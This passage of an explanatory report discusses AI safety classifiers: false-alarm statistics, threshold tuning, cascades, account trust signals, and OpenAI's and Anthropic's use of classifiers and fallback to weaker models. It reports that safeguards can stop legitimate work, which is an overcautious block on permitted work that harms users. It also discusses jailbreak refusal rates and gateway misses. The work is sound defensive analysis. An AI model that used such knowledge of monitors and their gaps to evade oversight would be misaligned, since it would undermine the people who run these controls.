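The live test's results were better, with 99.23% accuracy and no false alarms, but it included only 48 harmless prompts. Zero false alarms in 48 prompts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%. If the true rate were the 2.52% from the larger test, 48 harmless prompts would still produce no false alarms about 29% of the time.

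Chen picks the threshold that minimizes errors on validation data, with an extra penalty for each false alarm. About 60% of the test prompts are harmful. If the validation data have a similar mix, harmless prompts influence the threshold much less than they would in real traffic. An operator using this method should first weight the validation prompts to match the expected share of harmful ones.

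A cascade is more clearly worthwhile when the second classifier is slow. If an encoder took 22 milliseconds and sent 5% of prompts to a generative guard that took 744 milliseconds, as WildGuard did in an earlier test, screening would take 59 milliseconds on average, though users whose prompts went to the guard would still wait 766.

### Classifiers and fallback models in 2026

The largest AI developers now describe classifiers as a standard part of their services. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection against use in cyberattacks: the model's trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which appear to be hidden-state probes. The announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of the classifiers. It warns that the safeguards for the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, may slow or stop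 legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests leave out the production classifiers, which make jailbreaks much more difficult. When the target model refuses more attacks, a miss at the gateway has a lower expected harm, so the operator can set a somewhat higher blocking threshold. The operator first has to check that the target also refuses the attacks that the gateway misses.

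Both developers also consider the user's account. OpenAI applies a more cautious refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. The base-rate formula shows why this can help. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is 8% if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, but 91% if one in ten is. A threshold that would be intolerable if applied to all users can therefore be reasonable for a small group with a record of abuse.

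Anthropic's recent models can also respond to a flag without refusing. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic, a narrow set of higher-risk requests either goes to a less capable model or is blocked. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes how to have a blocked request retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8. According to the guide, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals produce the same stop reason, but a separate field identifies the classifier responsible, so developers can count the two separately. The change log of the model's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, records that the safeguard on frontier language-model development also triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

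How often this happens is less clear. The website Tech Jacks Solutions attributes to Anthropic an early figure of fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, which nobody outside the company had verified. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the shadow deployment, which is a share of queries, because a session can contain many queries and is counted if any one of them is flagged.

With fallback, a false alarm does less harm because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If it did a fifth as much harm as a refusal, the blocking threshold in the earlier example would fall from about 1% to 0.2%, and the gateway could catch more harmful prompts. But catching a harmful prompt also helps less if the weaker model answers it. An operator who wants to use fallback should therefore test the known attacks on the fallback model too, and block outright those that it answers with dangerous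 detail.
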